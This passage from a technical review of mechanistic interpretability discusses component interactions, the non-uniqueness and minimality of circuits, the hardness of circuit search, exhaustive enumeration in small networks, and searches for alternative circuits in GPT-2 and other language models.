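| a | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| b | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| a and b | 1 | 2/3 | +1/3 |

Ablating one head at a time gives an effect of 0 for each head, which suggests that neither matters. The least-squares fit to all four results gives each head an effect of 1/3. This fit overestimates the effect of removing either head alone and underestimates the effect of removing both. Since the measurements contain no noise, repeating them would not shrink these errors.

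The fit needs a term for the pair. Let $z_a$ be 1 if the experimenter removes head $a$ and 0 otherwise, and likewise for $z_b$:

$$\text{cost} = x_a z_a + x_b z_b + x_{ab}\, z_a z_b$$

The only solution is $x_a = x_b = 0$ and $x_{ab} = 1$, and it fits exactly. This version of the problem is well-posed because it has three unknowns and three independent measurements.

A network with 64 components has 2,016 pairs, so the list grows to 2,080 effects. Erramilli built an artificial system of this size in which only four effects were nonzero. Methods limited to single-component effects explained less than half of the variance in held-out interventions, even with 256 measurements. A sparse method with pair terms found the right pairs and predicted well with 64 to 72 measurements. The sparse method also needed interventions that varied the components separately. If an experimenter always removes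 $a$ and $b$ together, then $z_a$, $z_b$ and $z_a z_b$ are always equal, and the experimenter cannot tell from the data which of the three terms is responsible.

Whether an interaction appears depends partly on the choice of components. Erramilli used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, to build networks that detect the letter A followed by B. An additive fit was perfect when the components included the finished detector. When they included only the detector's inputs (whether the previous letter is A and whether the current one is B), an additive fit to the same computation explained about half of the variance, and adding the product of the two inputs restored a perfect fit.

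### Interactions in GPT-2 and Qwen

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit has interactions of this kind. Erramilli ablated three groups of its heads, separately and together: the three Name Mover Heads, eight Backup Name Mover Heads and two Negative Name Mover Heads. On the original prompt template, removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, compared with the 0.813 expected if the effects were additive, so these two groups behave like a weaker version of heads $a$ and $b$.

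The Name Movers interact even more strongly with the negative heads. Averaged over eight kinds of prompt, removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.270 when the Name Movers were active, but by only 0.440 when the Name Movers had been removed. Erramilli attributes this to the negative heads suppressing names that earlier heads have copied, which leaves them little to suppress when the Name Movers are missing. This interaction was the largest of the three on every kind of prompt, whether the ablation used averages or zeros. The measured effect of the negative heads therefore differs by a factor of about five depending on whether the Name Movers are active, so an investigator who reports it should also state which other heads were active.

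Erramilli also tested how well each model predicted 239 other removals, many of them partial, on one template. The additive model's average error was 0.386. Adding the interaction between Name Movers and negative heads reduced it to 0.259, while adding the one between Name Movers and backups reduced it only to 0.377. Backup matters most when all the Name Movers are gone, which is rare among partial removals. The importance of an interaction therefore depends on which interventions the investigator samples. When Erramilli removed all three groups, about 0.32 of the change remained after subtracting every single-group and pairwise effect.

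A test on Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger chat model, gave a different result. Erramilli pushed the model's activations along eight directions, each in a different layer and each based on the difference between harmful and benign prompts, then compared the probabilities of four ways to begin a refusal with those of four ways to begin complying. After fitting the results for pushes of strength 0.5 and 1.0, Erramilli predicted those for strength 0.75 on new prompts and new combinations of pushes. An additive model with a correction for scale explained 98.29% of the variance. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of directions raised this to 98.35% and left the average error essentially unchanged. The 95% interval for the improvement in average error ran from −3.6% to 5.7%, so a small benefit remains possible.

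This result does not locate refusal in the network. Erramilli chose the eight directions in advance and notes that a direction can steer a behavior without representing the concept behind it. The estimated effects are also averages over prompts, so if a model refuses some requests by one mechanism and others by another, the average may not describe either mechanism.

### A subset as the unknown

Most circuit papers are after a subset of the graph. In this form, the forward map takes a circuit $C$ to $F(C)$, its output with everything outside it ablated. The measurement is the full model's output $F(G)$, and the solutions are all the circuits that come within a tolerance $\delta$ of it:

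$$\{\,C \subseteq G : \|F(C) - F(G)\| \le \delta\,\}$$

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply this definition to continuous regions of inputs and use verification software to prove that a circuit meets it. In their tests on vision networks, even infinitesimal changes to the input could make circuits that standard methods had found from sampled inputs unfaithful. Chen and colleagues count many more circuits as faithful, because they require only that a circuit's accuracy be at most $\varepsilon$ below the full model's. For example, a circuit that cut GPT-2's logit difference on an IOI prompt from 3.56 to 0.1 would still give the right name the higher logit.

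For the two heads, the solutions are {a}, {b} and {a, b}, and both {a} and {b} are minimal. No ablation can decide between them, because the table already covers every possible ablation. The EEG problem is different because the brain contains one actual pattern of currents, which the electrode readings don't determine. In the two-head network, nothing is hidden and both circuits work, so it is a mistake to ask for *the* sufficient circuit as if there were only one.

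*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification. An explanation is underspecified when there is too little evidence to choose among the candidates, as when several classifiers trained on a model's activations fit the same data equally well but would disagree on new data. Restricting the candidates, for example to simple ones, can help with underspecification but not with overdetermination, because {a} and {b} are equally simple and any preference that treats the two heads alike ranks them equally.

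The paper recommends richer interventions instead and works through a nearly identical example. Suppose both heads switch on when a certain word is in the prompt. The investigator takes a prompt without the word and copies in head $a$'s activation from a prompt with it, and the real model produces the behavior. Circuit {b} leaves out head $a$, so it wrongly predicts no change. Circuit {a} fails in the same way when the investigator copies in head $b$'s activation. Only {a, b} predicts every result.

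This restores uniqueness by changing the question from which components are enough to produce the behavior to which ones make a difference under some intervention. In a large network, where many components have a slight influence, an exact answer to the new question could include most of the model. The paper also acknowledges that backup pathways in real networks may be active only in some contexts, so researchers do not know in advance which interventions would separate them.

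### Checking Hadamard's conditions

A solution always exists because the whole network reproduces its own output, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham point out in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). The existence condition can fail only if circuit size is limited. For example, if a behavior needs two heads, no one-head circuit can produce it. The empirical part of most localization claims is that a *small* circuit is enough.

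The solution is not unique even without redundancy, because adding an irrelevant component to one solution gives another. Researchers therefore look for minimal circuits, but "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components, all with values of 0 or 1. The network's output is the XOR of the six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both compute the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. Identical components cancel in pairs, so the output is $x_2$.

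- A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. {v₁, v₆} qualifies, although v₆ does nothing.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks it. {v₁, v₂, v₃} qualifies, although one could remove v₂ and v₃ together.
- A subset-minimal circuit has no smaller working circuit inside it. {v₂, v₄} qualifies.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any working circuit. Here that is {v₁}.

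Five circuits in this network are subset-minimal: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. {v₁} shares no component with the other four. Choosing the circuit with the fewest components selects {v₁} here, but it leaves a tie in the example with two redundant heads.

A search that removes one component at a time does worse. After it discards v₆, removing any one of the remaining five components breaks the output, so it stops there even though one component would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating such a search until no single component can be removed yields a locally minimal circuit, which is a weak guarantee.

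Whether circuit localization is stable depends on how the investigator measures the distance between circuits. Suppose the output of head $a$ alone differs from the full model's output by 0.010, and that of head $b$ alone differs by 0.012. A search for the best one-head circuit returns {a}, but a measurement error of 0.003 could reverse the order and make the search return {b}. The Jaccard index of {a} and {b} is 0, so by that measure the result has changed completely. If distance is instead the difference between the circuits' outputs, the two are at most 0.022 apart, and the result has changed only slightly.

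A network has finitely many circuits, so if one is strictly best, it stays best under any small enough change in the data. But its lead over the runner-up can be so small that a change that occurs in real use, such as a new sample of prompts, makes a different circuit best. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes a way to guarantee stability, reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit.

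### A counting argument for rival circuits

The two-head example assumes redundancy from the start. Chen and colleagues try to derive it with a theorem whose basic idea is that a large network has so many circuits that some must produce nearly the same output. It relies on three assumptions:

1. Edges add their contributions to the residual stream, and ablating an edge replaces its contribution with a fixed value, normally zero. The proof leaves out layer normalization.
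2. On every prompt, the full model's top token leads the next one by a margin of at least $\gamma$, and the circuit's logits stay within $\gamma/2$ of the full model's. The circuit then picks the same token.
3. The effects of edges on the output are approximately additive, so a circuit's output is a constant plus the sum of its edges' contributions.

A case with four edges shows how the proof works. Suppose each edge adds 1, 2 or 3 to the logit difference on a single prompt. There are six possible two-edge circuits, but the two contributions in each must sum to one of five numbers, from 2 to 6. By the pigeonhole principle, at least two of the six circuits have the same sum.

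If the contributions are 3, 1, 2 and 2, the circuits {3, 1} and {2, 2} both add to 4 and share no edges. The 3 can also pair with either 2 to make 5, and the 1 with either 2 to make 3, but in each case the two matching circuits share an edge. To guarantee a match with little overlap, the proof needs more circuits with nearly equal sums than there are close variants of any one circuit.

In the general case, each edge has a list of $D$ contributions, where $D$ is the number of prompts times the number of output values tracked per prompt. The proof rounds each total to a multiple of $\delta$, which sorts the circuits into bins. If circuits have $s$ edges and no contribution exceeds $B$ in size, the number of bins is at most

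$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

If more than $K$ circuits have $s$ edges, two of them must share a bin. Chen and colleagues describe the number of bins as polynomial in $D$, but in their formula it grows exponentially. With two prompts instead of one, the four-edge example would have 25 possible pairs of sums for six circuits, so two circuits would no longer be guaranteed to share a bin.

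GPT-2 small's graph has about 32,500 edges, so it contains roughly 10¹⁹³⁷ circuits of 1,000 edges. Suppose that $B$ equals $\delta$. Then there are enough circuits to guarantee a match for $D$ up to 586, such as one logit difference on each of 586 prompts. But Chen and colleagues observed an overlap in GPT-2 with a Jaccard index of 0.041, and their condition for a match with that much overlap or less holds only for $D$ up to 4. Rival circuits can still exist when the condition fails, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

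A match between two circuits also doesn't show that either one matches the full model. In the example, the circuits {3, 1} and {2, 2} each give a logit difference of 4, which favors the right answer but is only half of the 8 that all four edges give together. The theorem does not derive closeness to the full model, because its second assumption already includes it.

Strict additivity makes that closeness hard to achieve. Let $T$ be the total contribution of all the edges. If two circuits with no shared edges each contribute $T$, the remaining edges must contribute $-T$. In the example, a fifth edge with a contribution of −4 would do this. Heads $a$ and $b$ need no such cancellation because their effects are not additive, so the third assumption excludes the simplest form of redundancy.

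Additivity is doubtful for circuits because slopes describe small changes, and running a circuit of 1,000 edges alone means switching off about 97% of the graph. Attention, layer normalization and MLP blocks all respond nonlinearly to changes of that size. In Erramilli's IOI experiments, removing only the five Name Mover and negative heads produced an interaction of 1.83. The theorem makes rival circuits plausible, but Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they found such circuits by direct search.

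### The cost of finding and counting circuits

The number of solutions a problem has doesn't determine how hard it is to find one. Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component and ablating neurons by setting their activations to zero.

Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Requiring the circuit to work on all possible inputs puts the problem in a class believed to be harder still. The difficulty remains when the network is shallow or when a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient algorithms for all five kinds of approximation they considered.

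Counting sufficient circuits is at least as hard. It is #P-complete for a given input, which rules out an efficient general method for finding how many other sufficient circuits exist.

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. If components were removed one at a time in some fixed order, a single removal would at some point have to break the behavior, because the full network works and the empty one does not. Binary search finds such a point in about 15 tests for 32,500 components, but the result depends on the order, as it does with ACDC. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find truly minimal ones. They think this helps explain why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

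They also define a necessary circuit as a set that shares at least one component with every sufficient circuit. For the two heads, the only such set is {a, b}, whereas there are two minimal sufficient circuits. Removing a necessary circuit always breaks the behavior, even if there are backups. Finding a small one is also NP-hard, and no efficient approximation is available.

A more practical option is to list a few suspected components and test whether removing each combination of them changes the output. The number of tests roughly doubles with each added component, but ten heads need only 1,023. In the two-head case, these tests would reveal the redundancy.

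These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results also concern individual neurons in multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). They apply to transformers when researchers search for circuits among MLP neurons, but do not directly show how hard it is to search among a few hundred attention heads.

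## Counting every possible answer in small networks and neuron groups

No efficient general method can count the working circuits in a large network, but in a network with only a few neurons, a computer can test every possible circuit. Maxime Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (February 2025). They trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and found that many different explanations of the same network's behavior met the field's usual criteria.

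### Every explanation of an XOR network

Their main example was XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested the two strategies that interpretability researchers generally follow.

In the *where-then-what* approach, the investigator first looks for a circuit that reproduces the network's output and then interprets that circuit as an algorithm, such as a combination of logic gates. The search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 went roughly this way.

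In *what-then-where*, the investigator first writes down an algorithm that could produce the behavior, then looks for neurons whose activations correspond to its intermediate steps. For the neurons to count as a match, changing their activations must also affect the network's output in the same way that changing the corresponding step affects the algorithm's output.

With where-then-what, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 circuit-interpretation pairs. With what-then-where, they fixed two candidate algorithms in advance and found 159 perfect minimal mappings from them to the network. So even an investigator who already knew the algorithm would not have known where in the network to place it.

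XOR has only four possible inputs and the search covered every candidate, so the result reflects non-identifiability rather than noise, a shortage of data or an unlucky search.

### Two readings of one circuit

It may seem odd that a single circuit can have hundreds of interpretations. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives a small example with a network whose weights the blogger chose by hand. It has three hidden neurons, and on binary inputs their activations are very close to

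$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2, \qquad h_3 = \text{AND}(x_1, x_2)$$

The output neuron switches on when $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ is greater than 1/2. This gives XOR, and there are two ways to describe how.

One description pairs each of the first two neurons with the third. The difference $h_1 - h_3$ is 1 when only $x_1$ is on, and $h_2 - h_3$ is 1 when only $x_2$ is on. The output neuron adds the two differences and switches on if either is 1, so it is an OR gate.

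The other description uses $1 - h_3$, which is 1 unless both inputs are on (NAND), and $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$, which is 1 if at least one input is on (OR). They add up to $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 + 1$, so the output neuron switches on when their sum is greater than 3/2. This happens only when both signals are 1, so the output neuron is an AND gate.

| x₁ | x₂ | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | NAND | OR | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
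| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Interventions don't distinguish between the two descriptions. If an experimenter adjusts the hidden neurons so that the "only x₁" and "only x₂" signals take any combination of 0 and 1, including (1, 1), which never occurs naturally, the output is always the OR of the two. If the experimenter does the same with the NAND and OR signals, the output is always their AND. Both descriptions pass this test because the output neuron responds to a single number, which each description splits into two parts in a different way.

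The blogger concludes that whether the network has a "true mechanism" is subjective and depends on which building blocks a person finds useful. That goes a little far, since one can correctly say that the output neuron compares $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ with 1/2 without choosing a side. But this description does little more than restate the weights, and people want interpretations because weights are hard to understand.

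### What makes the count go up or down

Méloux and colleagues found more valid explanations in wider networks and fewer in networks that had learned several tasks at once. They also found 3,209 circuits in part of a larger network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, follows up on these conditions. It also uses small perceptrons and Boolean tasks, and it too reports many more equivalent circuits when the hidden layers are larger. Methods that train networks to be sparse, such as penalizing the absolute size of the weights (L1 regularization), correlated only weakly with uniqueness in these experiments.

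Task complexity was a strong predictor, but its effect depended on what was counted. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, while the number of redundant circuits increased.

The number of circuits can rise without any new mechanism. Ten idle neurons turn one working circuit into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, since each can be included or left out. Requiring circuits to be minimal removes these duplicates, but not the ones that arise when two neurons carry the same signal. A count such as 3,209 is therefore good evidence that the location is ambiguous, but does not reliably show how many different mechanisms the network uses.

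Research on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, also suggests that two descriptions can differ less than they seem to. Earlier researchers had argued that transformers trained on this task learn one of two unrelated mechanisms, called Clock and Pizza. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reanalyzes the same architectures and finds that both implement the same abstract algorithm, with geometrically equivalent representations. These were separately trained networks, but the same can be true of rival circuits inside one network.

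### Trying to break the tie

If several circuits get every answer right, a natural next step is to test them more strictly. *Which Circuit is it?*, a series of posts about experiments on tiny networks, does this for XOR. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several subsets of the neurons gave perfect accuracy, and many of these subsets did not contain one another, so removing unnecessary neurons would not have reduced them to a single circuit.

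The series first compares only the candidates' outputs with the full network's. The tests added noise to the inputs and scaled them far outside the normal range (10 instead of 1, for example), but did not distinguish between two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44. In a second network, trained with almost no noise in its inputs, the candidates did behave differently, but one circuit did best with noise and another did best on scaled inputs.

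The results were less reliable in the second network because training had barely constrained its behavior on inputs other than the four standard ones. If the full network's behavior on those other inputs is an accident of training, there is little reason to prefer a circuit for matching it.

*Poking and editing the circuits*, the third post, turns to interventions, which it divides by place and by strength:

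- Changing neurons inside the circuit to values within their normal range favored circuit 34, because its output changed more nearly as the full network's did. The gap was small.
- Pushing the same neurons to extreme values told the author little, since most circuits passed. The likely reason is that the neurons' response flattens out at extremes.
- Changing neurons outside the circuit within their normal range had little effect, so both leading candidates passed.
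- Pushing outside neurons to extreme values broke every candidate.

The last result casts doubt on any claim that the circuit contains everything relevant. But it depends on activations the network would never produce by itself, and an explanation of normal behavior may not need to hold under them.

The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, uses activation patching between pairs of inputs and treats the whole circuit as one component. Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but they differed on two tests of the rest of the network. The first tested whether everything outside the circuit could restore the behavior without the circuit, and the second tested whether disturbing everything outside would destroy the behavior. Circuit 34 scored best on both.

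Interventions settled which neurons to include but not which connections. Circuit 34 has several versions with the same neurons and different edges. All of them scored the same, and some were not contained in others. The network had four hidden neurons, and the author could check every candidate and knew the correct output. Even so, output tests alone did not identify a single circuit, and interventions identified only its neurons.

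### All 4,096 subsets of a neuron group

Language models are too large for exhaustive testing, but small groups of neurons inside them are not. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, took groups of 12 neurons from the MLP blocks of pre-trained models and intervened on all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of each group. A public demonstration by the company Goodfire prompted the work. In it, removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King*, and Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group is necessary.

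To choose the 12 neurons, Yavuz first estimated every candidate's effect with gradients and then measured many of them directly. Yavuz picked the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the six with the next highest estimates. All interventions were at the last token of the prompt. The metric, which Yavuz calls the margin, was the logit difference between the right answer and one particular wrong answer.

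### Neurons that matter equally for every capital

The first study gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing several of the selected neurons together lowered the margin by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. On ten new questions, zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 24%.

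The margin hardly changed when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, even though the earlier result would be a good localization result by the usual standards.

The activations were nearly the same for every question. Their typical size was 2.53, but a neuron's activation typically differed from its average over the other questions by only 0.12. Zero ablation therefore removed a nearly constant value that the model relies on, while resampling replaced it with almost the same value.

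Both measurements are correct, but they measure different things. The neurons help the model answer, as a power supply helps a calculator add, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm. An investigator who used only zero ablation and a random control could not have noticed this. The result also weakens the case for treating additivity and transfer as signs of a good explanation, because a neuron that does the same thing on every prompt will tend to have both.

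Even here the group had no unique core. For each question, 15 to 306 minimal subsets each accounted for half of the group's total effect.

### Turning Scar into Simba

The second study used two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must identify the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer the bridge. The margin here is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba".

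Yavuz wrote 20 such chains and tried them on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but combined them correctly only about half of the time, so 10 or 11 chains per model qualified. For each chain, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question. The answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked the bridge above the right answer.

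| Model | Chains that the full group flipped | Smallest flipping subset, by chain | Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. The last column counts chains in which two minimal subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone. A subset is minimal if no smaller part of it can flip the answer, which is stricter than requiring that the flip fail whenever any single neuron is dropped from the subset.

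Yavuz counted sets of neurons that are enough to change the answer when overwritten, with the rest of the network still running. These sets differ from the rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted in the XOR experiments, which can do the task without the rest of the network. A network can contain two of Yavuz's sets without having any backup mechanism.

Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 when patched, and the effects add up. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons will flip the answer, and two groups of five can have no neurons in common. If the margin starts at 4, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so the difference in overlap comes only from the starting margin.

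Yavuz's data fit this picture fairly well. The effects within each group were roughly additive, although a subset's effect was on average somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' individual effects. Across the three models, 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4 had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. (At a margin of 4, the right answer is about 55 times as probable as the bridge.) On the seven chains that all three models could answer, Qwen had the largest margins and had disjoint subsets in one chain, compared with four for Llama and five for Gemma.

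Yavuz describes the link with confidence as exploratory. The cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the Qwen results, and the less confident answers also came from different chains, so something else about those chains could be responsible. The arithmetic above still gives some reason to expect the link to hold up.

There are two more reasons for caution about the disjoint subsets. First, Yavuz identified them from the margin and did not check what text the model would write. Yavuz did check four subsets of four neurons for the Lion King chain in Qwen, and each made the model write "Simba", but all four shared two neurons. Second, some of the effect is disruption. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question, which carry no information about the bridge, lowered the margin by 85 to 92% in the typical chain, nearly enough for a flip.

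The groups were at least specific to their chains. Their neurons lowered the margin by more than 150% on their own chain, but typically by only 9 to 18% on other chains. Rewording a question left the ranking of the subsets almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. An investigator could therefore find that a group behaves consistently across paraphrases and still be unable to tell which of its neurons are responsible.

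### The limits of twelve neurons

An exhaustive search can establish that no alternative exists, which other searches can't do. Yavuz searched exhaustively and found that, in nine of the more confident chains, every pair of flipping subsets shared at least one neuron.

But this holds only among the 12 neurons. Another set elsewhere in the model might flip the same answer, so more chains may have disjoint flipping subsets than the table shows, and the smallest flipping subsets may be smaller than those listed. The selection also favored neurons with strong individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Testing 24 neurons would raise the number of subsets from 4,096 to almost 17 million.

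Random sampling is a poor substitute for exhaustive counting when interactions are rare. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which studies artificial networks whose wiring follows a map of real neurons, describes a circuit in which one pair of neurons interacts strongly. Twenty-four randomly chosen pairs showed no interaction. Whether a circuit counts as unique also depends on the permitted error. The smallest certified circuit in *ApproxBrain* has 148 neurons and is unique when the permitted error is 0.05. At 0.10, different circuits of 148 or 149 neurons also pass.

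### Are the toy networks too large for their tasks?

One objection to the XOR results is that these networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have far more adjustable numbers than their tasks require. Even the hand-built network with three hidden neurons has 13 weights and biases to produce four answers. With so much spare capacity, a network is likely to contain more than one part that can do the task by itself. A language model has to fit an enormous range of text, so it may have less room for duplication.

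Some of the evidence supports this. Networks that learned several tasks had fewer explanations, and wider networks had more. The workshop paper also found more redundant circuits for simpler tasks.

However, a localization claim is about one behavior, and a model that is short of capacity overall can still have plenty to spare for that behavior. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has backup heads for completing a sentence with the right name. Yavuz's models also had to learn much more than facts about Disney films, yet 17 of the 28 flipped chains had disjoint flipping subsets. For the reasons above, this is weaker evidence of redundancy than it might seem.

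So the objection is a good reason not to extrapolate from 85 circuits in an XOR network to thousands for each behavior in a language model, or from Yavuz's chains to disjoint alternatives for 60% of factual answers. The chains were few, one person wrote them, and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. Nobody has enumerated circuits for a representative sample of behaviors, even in a small language model, and the number of subsets makes it unlikely that anyone will.

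Even given this objection, we cannot assume that a circuit which passes the usual tests is the only one. A single counterexample refutes that assumption, and the criteria that failed to pick out one circuit in a network with a handful of neurons are largely the ones that researchers apply to language models. In those models, researchers have to search for alternative circuits instead of listing them all. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a search to recover a whole family of minimal circuits, whereas a greedy method would stop at one. If such a search finds a second circuit, the location is ambiguous, but if it finds none, it may have missed one.

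## Searching language models for alternative circuits

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for alternative circuits and concluded that the model has many mechanisms for the same task. A month later, Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits with very different edges, in five other models, but concluded that these circuits all perform the same computation. The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu.

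### Penalizing overlap

DiscoGP, the method that trains an on-off switch for each edge, involves random starting values and random noise, so repeated runs give different circuits. Two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found this way had a Jaccard index of 0.185. To push circuits further apart, they ran the search once, recorded the selected edges as a set $R$, and searched again with a penalty on those edges:

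$$\text{total} = L_F + w_S L_S + w_C L_C + w_O L_O$$

Training minimizes this total, and each $w$ sets the weight of one term. $L_F$ and $L_S$ are DiscoGP's usual terms for fidelity and sparsity, and the completeness term $L_C$ favors circuits whose removal breaks the behavior. The new term, for overlap, is

$$L_O = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the whole graph and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as training turns edge $e$ on. Reusing an edge from $R$ therefore costs more than using a new one. The penalty doesn't forbid reuse, so an edge that helps enough can still appear in both circuits.

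The least similar pair for IOI looked like this, with accuracy defined as the share of prompts on which the right name is more probable than the wrong one:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with everything else set to zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, which gives the Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice chance but still very low. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Most of the shared edges are in the early layers. Comparing components instead of edges gives a higher index of 0.642, but each circuit contains around 70% of all components, so random selections of the same sizes would score about 0.54.

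The same procedure also found pairs of very different circuits for tasks other than IOI. On a set of grammar tasks, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing", the pairs had indices between 0.051 and 0.075. On a task about Python documentation, the index was 0.110. All of these circuits had accuracies of at least 91%. In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size to GPT-2 small, repeated searches also found very different circuits for IOI, but those circuits averaged only about 80% accuracy.

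Other methods also return different circuits for the same task from one run to the next. By default, ACDC visits the heads within a layer in order of their index numbers, which are arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues changed only that order, 608 edges appeared in at least one of the resulting IOI circuits, and 174, about half of an average circuit, appeared in all of them. Those runs used corrupted activations in the pruned edges. With zeros instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and had only 302 in common. EAP selected different edges when the prompts contained different names, although its circuits did relatively poorly on the task. The agreement between runs of Edge Pruning depended on its training loss.

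### Eleven edges in every circuit

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalized search for IOI 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they contained 7,382 different edges, almost a quarter of the graph, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Across the nine tasks, the number of edges common to all runs ranged from 9 to 37. Chen and colleagues conclude that more searching does not lead to a common core.

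The IOI data suggest otherwise. An intersection can only shrink as circuits are added, so a small one is expected. But if each circuit were replaced by a random set of the same number of edges, the chance that even one edge would appear in all 20 would be around 1 in 10²⁶. The intersection also fell to 11 edges with the sixteenth circuit and stayed there for the remaining four, even though the penalty discouraged reusing edges.

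The model still exceeds 90% accuracy when everything except those 11 edges is set to zero, and it does no better than guessing when only those edges are removed. About 1% of a typical circuit is therefore enough for most of the prompts. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so two circuits can share the most important edges and still score near zero. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues write that one can interpret the edges common to all runs as "essentially indispensable".

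### A three-edge circuit

Starting from the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues tested every subset and found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy on its own. Its edges form a single path:

1. from the input to the MLP block in layer 0,
2. from that block to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10),
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

The wiring suggests how such a small circuit could work. An attention head has query and key inputs, which determine how much it attends to each position, and a value input, which determines what it copies from there. In this circuit, the query and key inputs are zero everywhere, so the head should attend equally to all positions and average their values. The repeated name then counts twice and the other name once. Wang and colleagues classified head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, meaning it lowers the logits of names it attends to. It would lower the repeated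 name's logit more, which leaves the right name ahead.

If this is correct, the circuit just counts names, and prompts from *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) could be used to test this. One prompt mentions the right name three times and the other name twice, so a circuit that just counts names should choose the wrong one.

It would also mean that head 10.7, which works against the right answer in the full model, is the only source of it in the isolated circuit. This is possible because zero ablation removes every competing contribution, so even a slight preference for one name determines the answer. An accuracy of 86.7% therefore shows that the path carries usable information about which name is repeated, but not that the full model answers this way.

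To find out whether the model needs the three edges, Chen and colleagues removed them from the otherwise intact network:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8 to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3 to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

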